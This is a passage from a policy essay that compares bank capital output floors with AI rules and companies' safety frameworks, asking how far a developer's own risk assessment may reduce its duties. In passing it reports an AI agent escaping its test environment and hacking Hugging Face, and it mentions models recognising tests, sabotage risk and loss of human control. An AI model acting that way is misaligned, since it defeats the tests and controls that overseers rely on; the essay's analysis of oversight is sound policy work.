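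Banks also still use their own judgement on credit risk. US law bars regulators from relying on outside credit ratings, so a bank has to decide for itself whether a company is investment grade. In countries that don't use ratings, the Basel standard gives investment-grade companies a lower risk weight, but only if their securities trade publicly. The US proposal drops that condition. The EU made its exception for the same group of borrowers and for the same reason, which is that a uniform weight of 100% is too high for many of them.

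### Barr's objections and Bowman's defence

The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to put the proposals out for consultation, and the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, unanimously approved the two it shared with the Federal Reserve, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 attempt, cast the Federal Reserve's one vote against.

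Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, counted more than 20 material departures from the Basel standard that lower requirements. He called the output floor a cornerstone of the agreement and warned that rejecting it would encourage other countries to do the same, leading to a "race to the bottom". He also wanted to keep the second calculation, because two methods that assess risk differently can catch different errors. He argued that banks could easily keep making it, since the standardised approach is relatively simple.

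Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, responded in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* that the deviations were modest and that many had only a minor effect on capital. She considered the largest to be the removal of credit risk models, which leaves American banks with higher requirements than their foreign competitors. She thought regulators should ask whether a rule fits the risks of US banks, not whether it matches the international text.

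The staff estimated how the plans would change requirements for highest-quality capital at the largest banks. These estimates help separate the dispute about the floor from the dispute about the total.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for global banks | −3.8% |
| Stress tests, trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests, other changes | +1.9% |
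| Total | −4.8% |

The surcharge is extra capital for banks whose failure would do the most damage, and the stress tests set a further buffer by estimating a bank's losses in a severe recession. Most of the reduction comes from these two. The Basel part, which omits the output floor, raises requirements slightly. So Bowman's argument about credit risk models is the stronger one, and Barr's concern about the overall fall in capital applies to the rest of the package. Barr put the reduction in Tier 1 requirements for the global banks at 6.0%, or $60 billion, including the effect of an earlier change to the leverage ratio.

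Barr's case is stronger on market risk, where banks would still use their own models, with a cap on the results but no floor. He also noted that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. In Blum's model, the minimum should be higher when supervision is weaker, but the proposal sets no minimum for trading models beyond the leverage ratio.

### The Collins Amendment and the final vote

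The amendment complicates the plan to have the largest banks make only one calculation. If they stop using the standardised approach that applies to smaller banks, their requirements could fall below the level that approach sets, and the law forbids minimum requirements lower than the generally applicable ones. Barr pointed out that keeping both calculations would ensure compliance.

Whether the law still requires the old comparison depends on which requirements count as generally applicable. The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that the Federal Reserve's existing rules describe the standardised approach as the method for the generally applicable requirements of all the institutions it regulates, and that the proposal to revise that approach does not change this sentence. On that reading, the comparison would still be required. The regulators might instead argue that each group of banks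 now has its own general requirements, but then the amendment would hardly constrain them, because any set of rules would be its own floor.

This legal obstacle exists because Congress wrote the floor into a statute, the Collins Amendment. US regulators can reinterpret the amendment, but only Congress can repeal it. By contrast, regulators could leave out the Basel output floor by not proposing it.

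Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date, EconoTimes reported. The board has since scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the official meeting notice.

### Whether other countries are following

The race that Barr feared had partly begun before March 2026, as governments put off rules they had already accepted because they could not be sure that others would apply them. When the PRA moved Britain's start to 2027, it cited uncertainty about the American rules. The EU postponed its new market risk rules to 2026 and then to 2027 because it did not want its banks to face them before their American competitors did. Canada's first delay had a similar motive.

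So far the effect has been more on timing than on the number. The EU and Britain still have 72.5% in their rules, and OSFI has suspended its increases without abandoning that level. A foreign government that wanted to copy the American approach in full would also have to abolish credit risk models, which would raise requirements for many of its banks. The danger is that it would drop the floor but keep the models. For European banks with large mortgage portfolios, that would be far more generous than anything the United States has proposed.

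## Where AI rules let a developer's assessment reduce its duties

The output floor depends on the standardised approach, which gives regulators a figure to compare with a bank's own. Several AI rules also let a developer's assessment of its own product change its duties. Some of these rules start from a definite list of duties, which could serve the same purpose as the standardised figure, while others leave the developer to write the list.

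### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes choosing job applicants, judging who should get a loan and running critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must then manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system.

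A provider can avoid nearly all of this by concluding that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has compiled the Act as it stands after this year's amendments. Under Article 6(3), at least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
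- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

A program that converts job applications to a common format would probably meet the first condition, while one that decides whom to interview would meet none. A program that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. The provider could call this preparatory work, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries may reject people because of what the program left out. All four conditions depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines.

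Under Article 6(4), the provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval, whereas a bank must use the standardised approach until its supervisor has accepted its model. Article 80 provides for fines, but only after an authority investigates and finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

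A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions and its provider's assessment is favourable. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work or whether they will repay a debt. If the program that reformats applications also scored the applicants, its provider would have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, even if the scores had looked harmless in tests.

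The profiling rule therefore sets a floor at 100% of the default duties for systems that profile people. For the other systems on the list, the floor is little more than registration and a written assessment. A provider can still argue that its system doesn't profile anyone, but an inspector can check what a system does with personal data more easily than a forecast of harm. The EU's output-floor exception for unrated companies is harder to check, because a bank qualifies for it through its own estimate of how likely the company is to default.

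The Commission may add to the four conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must remove a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. Article 6(8) forbids any change by the Commission that would lower the overall level of protection. That limit binds only the Commission, so the EU's lawmakers can loosen the conditions by amending the Act.

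The default also relies heavily on the provider. For most listed uses, the provider alone checks its compliance. Biometric systems need a check by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied official standards. Banks also calculate their own standardised figure, but the regulator supplies the risk weights. By contrast, the AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a provider had done so.

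### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the self-assessment in Article 6(3) and (4) unchanged, but providers no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons in the database entry. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, so the public can see, for example, that a company calls its system preparatory, but not why. For police, migration and border systems, the entry is not public and does not include the condition.

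The lawmakers kept registration because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They defended the shorter entry as more proportionate, and national authorities can still ask for the full assessment. But an authority with a small staff has to choose which assessments to request, and the summaries would have helped it do so.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers misjudge their systems under Article 6(3). Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. Paul, Weiss' client alert *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that draft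 guidelines appeared around the same time as the final text of the Omnibus.

### Models above the compute threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those with the most advanced capabilities and the potential for large-scale harm. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

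Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion fragments would put it just above the threshold.

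The number of computing operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, just as a 100% risk weight for every unrated company is a crude measure of credit risk. But a developer can't lower that number by judging its model to be safer. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It might argue that an inefficient training run left the model far behind the most advanced ones. The Commission rejects arguments that the provider has not supported well enough, and Article 52 does not suspend any duties while the Commission decides.

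If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

This procedure is closer than Article 6(3) to a supervisor's approval of a bank's model, because the default applies first and the firm needs the regulator's agreement to leave it. But if the Commission agrees, all the systemic-risk duties end at once, and only the duties that apply to every general-purpose model remain. If the model is open-source, most of the documentation duties end too, because the Act exempts open models without systemic risk from them. The Omnibus did not change the threshold or the procedure for contesting it.

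### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A developer that accepts the classification makes another assessment to decide how much protection its model needs. Article 55 gives little detail on this assessment, so the EU's Code of Practice supplies it. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets Article 55.

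Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. It may not release the model until it finds the risks acceptable.

The developer also defines "acceptable". For each risk, it sets tiers based mainly on what a model can do and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must justify the tiers and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do.

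A developer that signs the Code both estimates the risk and decides how much protection that level of risk requires. A bank that uses an internal model has less freedom, because the Basel formula turns its estimates into a capital requirement.

The Code limits this freedom in three ways:

- Every developer must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
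- Each risk must be acceptable separately, and so must the overall risk. A developer therefore can't offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk, as a bank can offset one portfolio with another under the aggregate output floor.
- The developer must send its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before release it must also send a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.

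The AI Office can question those reasons, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act. But the Code doesn't require the office to approve the tiers or the report before release.

The Code also does not specify which safeguards against misuse a developer must use. It lists filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and limiting access to vetted users, but only as examples. A developer that finds its model's risks acceptable without these safeguards does not have to add any of them.

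### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces some duties for a new model that is no more dangerous than an older one, called a "safe reference model". The developer compares the two separately for each systemic risk, and must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, ignoring negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other change that would materially raise the risk.

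If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, or to give such evaluators free access afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't need to publish summaries of its framework and model report. It still has to carry out its own assessment, report to the AI Office and justify the comparison.

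This relief is sensible for a minor update, since a second round of outside tests would mostly repeat the first. But it takes effect immediately, on the developer's own judgement. The ECB, by contrast, withholds most of the relief a bank would get from changing its model until it has inspected the changed model.

One weakness is that any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference model, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This weakness should matter less as new models move further beyond those of 2025.

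Small differences between models could add up to a material one. Suppose each new model scores 2% higher than the last, and the developer reasonably treats each difference as immaterial. After ten models, the score is about 22% higher. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but the Code doesn't clearly state whether a model that skipped the outside tests meets that requirement. If it does, each model could become the reference for the next, and all ten could go without an independent evaluation.

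Test awareness can also distort the comparison, because the new model may recognise more of the benchmarks as tests than the old one did. Outside evaluators with their own methods might notice this, but the developer can now skip their evaluation.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception does not depend on how safe the model is, so a shortage of evaluators could leave even the most dangerous models without an outside test.

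### The Code's minimum for security

The Code is much more specific about protecting models from theft. A developer chooses which attackers to defend against, but must include insiders and a defined group of outside criminals. Samwald and colleagues describe that group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code lists measures such as strong encryption of stored models, a register of every copy and background checks on staff with access. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

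These requirements are a minimum that applies however safe the developer rates its model. The Code lets developers replace particular measures but not lower the objective those measures serve, so they can use better methods without reducing the protection.

The exemption from this floor depends on other companies' models. A developer does not have to apply any of the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But the Code does not specify whether the model must be less capable in every respect. A model could be less capable overall than a free one but more capable in biology, and the developer is the first to judge whether that matters.

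The exemption also grows without any decision by a regulator. Each time someone publishes a more capable model, developers of weaker models can drop their protection. That may do no harm where theft is concerned, but it makes the minimum required protection depend on how much the most permissive developer releases.

Of the four safeguards in the hypothetical law, the Code always requires only incident reports. It requires tests by outside evaluators unless the model resembles an older one or no evaluator is available, and it requires protection against theft unless a better model is free to download. It leaves monitoring of users up to the developer.

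### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. If the developer of such a model has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

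The developer must explain in its framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, when it applies safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or prescribe safeguards, so two developers with equally dangerous models could both comply while offering very different protection.

Other duties don't depend on the framework. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. These duties apply even if the developer's assessment finds no risk.

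SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty may also discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises less is less likely to be penalized.

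The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

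The prohibition would have applied whatever a developer's framework contained. As a default, however, it would have been as hard to divide into parts as a duty to be "safe". The amended law requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank regulator, to oversee developers.

### The companies' own frameworks

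Under both state laws, the safeguards depend on what companies write. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the leading developers' frameworks with the Code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was then at version 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at version 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at version 3.0.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the clearest default. Every model received at least a basic level of protection, called ASL-2, and the company had to apply the stricter ASL-3 measures unless it could show that the model was far enough from certain dangerous capabilities. If the company was unsure, it therefore had to apply ASL-3, as it did for Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's own chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model needed the stricter measures.

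Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, it needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leadership, which made the decision.

The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that relaxing the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The lower limit on OpenAI's safeguards would then depend on the least careful developer, which could start the kind of race that Barr feared between governments.

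Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" for several risks. When a model reached one, the company would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptably low, before making the model generally available. The framework also recommended a level of protection against theft for each capability. Google's own governance bodies assessed whether the safeguards were adequate.

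A company can also replace its framework altogether. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Such a revision may be reasonable because knowledge of AI risks changes quickly, but a bank can't revise the standardised approach when it finds the result too demanding.

### Which duties remain

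The table shows how far each assessment can reduce a developer's duties. It uses the versions of the company frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compared.

| Rule | Default duty | Who assesses | How far it can fall | What always remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses | All high-risk duties | Provider | To registration and a written assessment | Those two, and every duty if the system profiles people |
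| AI Act, models above 10^25 operations | Systemic-risk duties | Provider argues, Commission decides | To the duties for other general-purpose models | A copyright policy and, unless the model is open source, documentation |
| Code, outside evaluation | Independent tests for each systemic risk | Developer | To none, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" or no evaluator is available | The developer's own tests and a report to the AI Office |
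| Code, security | Protection against insiders and a defined group of criminals | Developer | To none, if a more capable model is free to download | Nothing for exempt models, the full objective for others |
| Code, safeguards against misuse | Whatever makes the risk acceptable | Developer, by its own criteria | No fixed limit | Assessment of four named risks |
| SB 53 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Developer | No fixed limit on safeguards | Publication, incident reports and truthful statements |
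| RAISE Act | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Developer | No fixed limit on safeguards | Publication and incident reports |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3, unless the company can show that ASL-2 is enough | Anthropic | To ASL-2 | ASL-2, until the company changes its policy |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards for models with "High" capability | OpenAI | To no special safeguards below "High" | Testing, until the company changes its framework |
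| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Safety case at a critical capability level | Google DeepMind | To no safety case below that level | Testing, until the company changes its framework |

The AI Act's rules for listed uses have the most complete default, because lawmakers wrote the duties and they apply unless the provider shows that an exception fits. A floor could therefore specify which of these duties remain after a favourable assessment. The profiling rule already keeps all of them for one group of systems.

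The systemic-risk rules have a clear threshold but broad duties. The duty to "assess and mitigate" is too vague to separate into parts that a developer's own assessment can reduce and parts that it can't. A fixed minimum would therefore have to refer to the Code's requirements on outside evaluation and security, which are specific enough for an inspector to see what a developer has left out. The Code's safeguards against misuse are too indefinite for this purpose because each developer decides what its model needs.

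SB 53, the RAISE Act and the company frameworks provide even less of a baseline for setting a floor. The two state laws fix what a developer must disclose, and a favourable assessment doesn't reduce that, but they let the developer set its safeguards in a framework it writes itself. If a state required every developer to keep at least 72.5% of the safeguards in its framework, a company could comply by publishing a weaker framework first.

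The default duties are therefore most clearly defined for uses such as hiring and lending, and least clearly defined for safeguards against people who would use a model to build weapons. A mistaken assessment could do far more damage in the weapons case, but lawmakers would have to write default duties for it before they could limit how far an assessment can reduce them.

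## Whether AI rules should have a floor

Even if the law set clear default duties for the most dangerous models, lawmakers would need a reason to hold a developer to some of those duties when its own tests had found little risk. Experience with banks provides part of that reason. But regulators understand loan losses far better than the dangers of advanced AI, so a floor that makes sense for banks may not make sense for AI developers.

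### Proposals that borrow from finance

Several recent proposals for AI rules are based on financial regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules in the United States, according to Lawfare. Google's follows the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release. Another proposal would make developers set aside capital, with a larger share for models whose behaviour outsiders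 can't verify. These proposals mainly concern who tests a model, who can stop it and who pays for the damage. They don't address how far a favourable self-assessment may reduce a developer's duties.

A short passage in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) comes closest to proposing an output floor for AI. Mehta wants developers to score each model they use internally by multiplying its training compute, its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Models with higher scores would face more independent audits, stricter network isolation and slower deployment. Because developers would gain from low scores, Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. Developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one,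 which would serve as the floor.

Mehta does not set a level for the floor. Suppose it were Basel's 72.5%, and a model took 10^26 operations to train. The model's values in the tables are 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, so its standard score is 4 × 10^25. The developer's own values are 0.4 and 0.2, which give a score of 8 × 10^24, a fifth of the standard one. The floor would raise that to 72.5% of the standard score, or 2.9 × 10^25.

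*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five industries combine risk estimates with some fixed requirements. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, though they don't discuss limits on how far a developer's own risk assessment can reduce its obligations.

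Neither work makes a full case for a floor. A case built on the experience of banks needs four claims:

- Developers' self-assessments are sometimes far too favourable.
- Regulators can't reliably tell which ones.
- The default duties fit most models well enough that an assessment far below them is more likely to be wrong than right.
- Missing a dangerous model costs more than burdening a safe one.

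### Errors in developers' assessments

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an agent running on two of its most advanced models. The models escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that the environment should have been isolated from the internet and that the agent had run without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of new models during development, according to Fortune (2026).

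OpenAI had badly misjudged its own precautions. In Mehta's formula, a model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so it scores close to zero however capable it is. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum reach for any highly capable model.

Even one company's risk assessments can vary in quality. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion, though it could still be true. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear in another report Anthropic wrote the same month, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. An error can also affect later models if a developer reuses the conclusion. Anthropic applied an earlier conclusion about sabotage, which METR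 (2025) reviewed, to future models within a stated scope.

These cases are too few to show that developers tend to underestimate risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that developers who don't work through full scenarios can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. A floor would be useful even if these errors were random, because only underestimates reduce safeguards. The bank studies suggest that developers may become biased once low estimates save them money, since German banks' risk estimates were lower where they affected required capital.

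### Regulators' ability to find the errors

Outsiders can check very little without a developer's help. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The people who can test advanced models well increasingly work in the private sector, and rigid hiring and pay rules make it hard for the government to attract them, according to Lawfare.

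Outside reviewers are already finding problems. METR found a weak argument in Anthropic's report, and because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, a regulator could examine each one closely. That would help, but reviewers can spot a gap in an argument more easily than a misleading test result. METR relied partly on non-public material that Anthropic shared, and after its 2025 review it acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process.

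Bank supervisors have far stronger powers and much more data than AI regulators, but the ECB still found more than 5,800 deficiencies in models that banks were already using. AI regulators are unlikely to do better soon. If they did, they could set a lower floor, as in Blum's model.

### What a large departure from the default suggests

Suppose 100 models fall under the same default duties, and some are so safe that a fifth of the usual protection would be enough. Assume that assessments always identify these models correctly, but sometimes mistake other models for equally safe ones. The table gives the chance that a model assessed as needing only a fifth of the usual protection needs more.

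| Models that really are that safe | If 2% of the others get such an assessment | If 10% of the others do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 28% | 66% |
| 10 | 15% | 47% |
| 20 | 7% | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 13% |

If five of 100 models are very safe and 10% of the others are wrongly assessed as very safe, about 14.5 models are assessed as very safe, 9.5 of them wrongly. If 40 are very safe, 46 are assessed that way, only six of them wrongly. A very favourable assessment is therefore suspicious if few models are much safer than the default assumption and large errors are common.

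Regulators have decades of loan losses to help judge whether a standardised risk weight is reasonable, yet bankers still dispute the result. Folpmers (2024), in *The CRR3 Output Floor*, calls the floor a counterintuitive backstop with its own inconsistencies. The European objection to the 100% weight for unrated companies is that many of them are much safer than that, which would put them towards the bottom of the table.

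AI regulators know much less and have no long record of disasters from which to calculate how much protection a model needs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that policymakers would still have to create most of what the system needs, including ways to measure risk, definitions of thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments.

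Touzet and colleagues explain why engineers can't show that general-purpose AI is safe in the way they do for a nuclear reactor. A reactor's designers choose a limited set of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, and show that the plant would survive each one. General-purpose AI has too many uses and too many unforeseen abilities for anyone to write a complete and stable list of such accidents. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as a loss of human control.

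If a default is little more than a guess, a large departure from it may mean only that the guess was poor. Mehta considers a similar objection, that ratios and buffers would give AI rules an appearance of rigour without the conditions that make these tools work in banking. In response, Mehta proposes treating the measures as provisional and testing them in pilot exercises. That is a sensible way to improve a default, but it doesn't justify relying on one before the exercises show that it works.

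A better reply is that the developer has no record of disasters either, and its tests measure only what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how. The lack of data therefore makes the default less reliable, which moves a case down the table. But it also makes large errors in assessments more common, which moves the case to the right-hand column. If ten models in 100 are very safe, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% increases the chance that a favourable assessment is wrong from 15% to 47%.

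This reply doesn't justify every default. Suppose a law covers all models above a compute threshold, and a developer trains a very large model that only forecasts the weather. If the developer concluded that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it would almost certainly be right, no matter how far its risk estimate fell below the default. The regulator could check what the model produces and exempt it on that basis, without accepting the developer's risk estimate.

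The reply works better for some safeguards than for others. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses is useful only if the model knows something dangerous about viruses, so its value depends on the question the assessment is meant to answer. The value of protection against theft depends less on that question. A thief may be able to remove a model's refusals and run it without monitoring, so tests of the model with its usual safeguards are a poor guide to what a stolen copy could do. Security specialists also have long experience of how thieves break into computer systems. Incident reports are most valuable when the assessment was wrong, because they are one way to discover the error.

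The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further. Touzet and colleagues say that it doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide measurements and tests, such as tests of hull strength. An AI regulator could similarly ask for proof that a developer has encrypted its models and restricted access to them. This would show that the safeguards exist, but not that they are enough.

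### A floor on a lenient default

A floor set as a percentage of the default requirement will be too low if the default is too low. Suppose a model needs 100 units of protection but the default requires only 60. A floor of 72.5% of the default then guarantees 43.5 units, less than half of what the model needs. Even a floor of 100% would guarantee only 60.

| Protection required by default | Guaranteed by a 72.5% floor | Guaranteed by a 90% floor |
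|---|---|---|
| 60 | 43.5 | 54 |
| 80 | 58 | 72 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 90 |
| 138 | 100 | 124 |

In this example, raising the default from 60 to 80 adds more protection than raising the floor level from 72.5% to 90%. A 72.5% floor would guarantee the full 100 units only if the default were about 138, which would overburden a developer that couldn't justify any relief. Risk.net's *Focus on Basel output floor calibration misses the point* criticised the Basel negotiators for fighting over a percentage before settling the standardised approaches. Lawmakers would make the same mistake if they agreed on a floor level for AI before writing the default duties.

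Default safeguards for AI could easily be too lenient. A list that suited one year's models may be too weak for the next year's. Developers may also have too much influence over the list, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly rely on the companies' own frameworks. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that OpenAI and at least one other company have frameworks that let them relax their safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. If a floor were set as a share of the safeguards in such a framework, it would fall when the company relaxed them.

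A company can also reinterpret its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Under rules set by law, a regulator or a court would settle such a dispute.

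*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that government must make the final decision on safety standards. It says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI would still let developers contribute their expertise, which regulators need, but not decide alone what the default contains.

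A lenient default can also make a floor misleading. In the example with 43.5 units, a developer could truthfully say that it met the legal minimum, and customers might take that as evidence of safety.

### The cost of missing a dangerous model

A floor will sometimes burden a developer whose model really is safe. Whether that burden is acceptable depends on how much harm the required safeguards prevent when a model is unsafe.

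In the bottom row of the earlier table, 40 models in 100 are very safe and 10% of the others get a favourable assessment by mistake, so there are about 6.7 correct favourable assessments for every wrong one. A floor then does more good than harm only if a safeguard prevents expected damage of at least 6.7 times its cost when the assessment is wrong. If protection against theft costs €10 million a year, it must prevent about €67 million in expected damage. Lowering the yearly chance of a €10 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €100 million, would be enough, but lowering it by half a percentage point, worth €50 million, would not.

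A large enough potential disaster can therefore justify a floor even when most of the favourable assessments are correct. There are also reasons to act before the harm occurs. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but Mehta notes that nothing comparable could contain a misaligned AI system once it had spread. Lawfare makes a similar point about irreversible harms that no payment could compensate for.

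This argument seems to justify any safeguard, including a ban, if the imagined disaster is terrible enough and the safeguard has even a tiny chance of preventing it. The calculation should count only the damage that a particular safeguard prevents, so a safeguard that doesn't work is worthless however great the danger. It should also count the safeguard's drawbacks beyond the developer's expenses. A delayed release postpones the model's benefits, and Mehta warns that high compliance costs could leave the market to the largest companies. A floor also reduces the reward for making a model safer, just as a floor in banking rules reduces the reward for lending to safer borrowers.

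The case for a floor is strongest for safeguards that impose little burden and would still work if the developer's risk assessment were wrong. Incident reports easily meet that test. Protection against theft probably does for the most capable models, because a stolen copy is hard to get back. Requiring a long delay before every release would need much better evidence, because it is burdensome and prevents little harm unless someone uses the time to find or fix a danger.

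### Refusing self-assessments altogether

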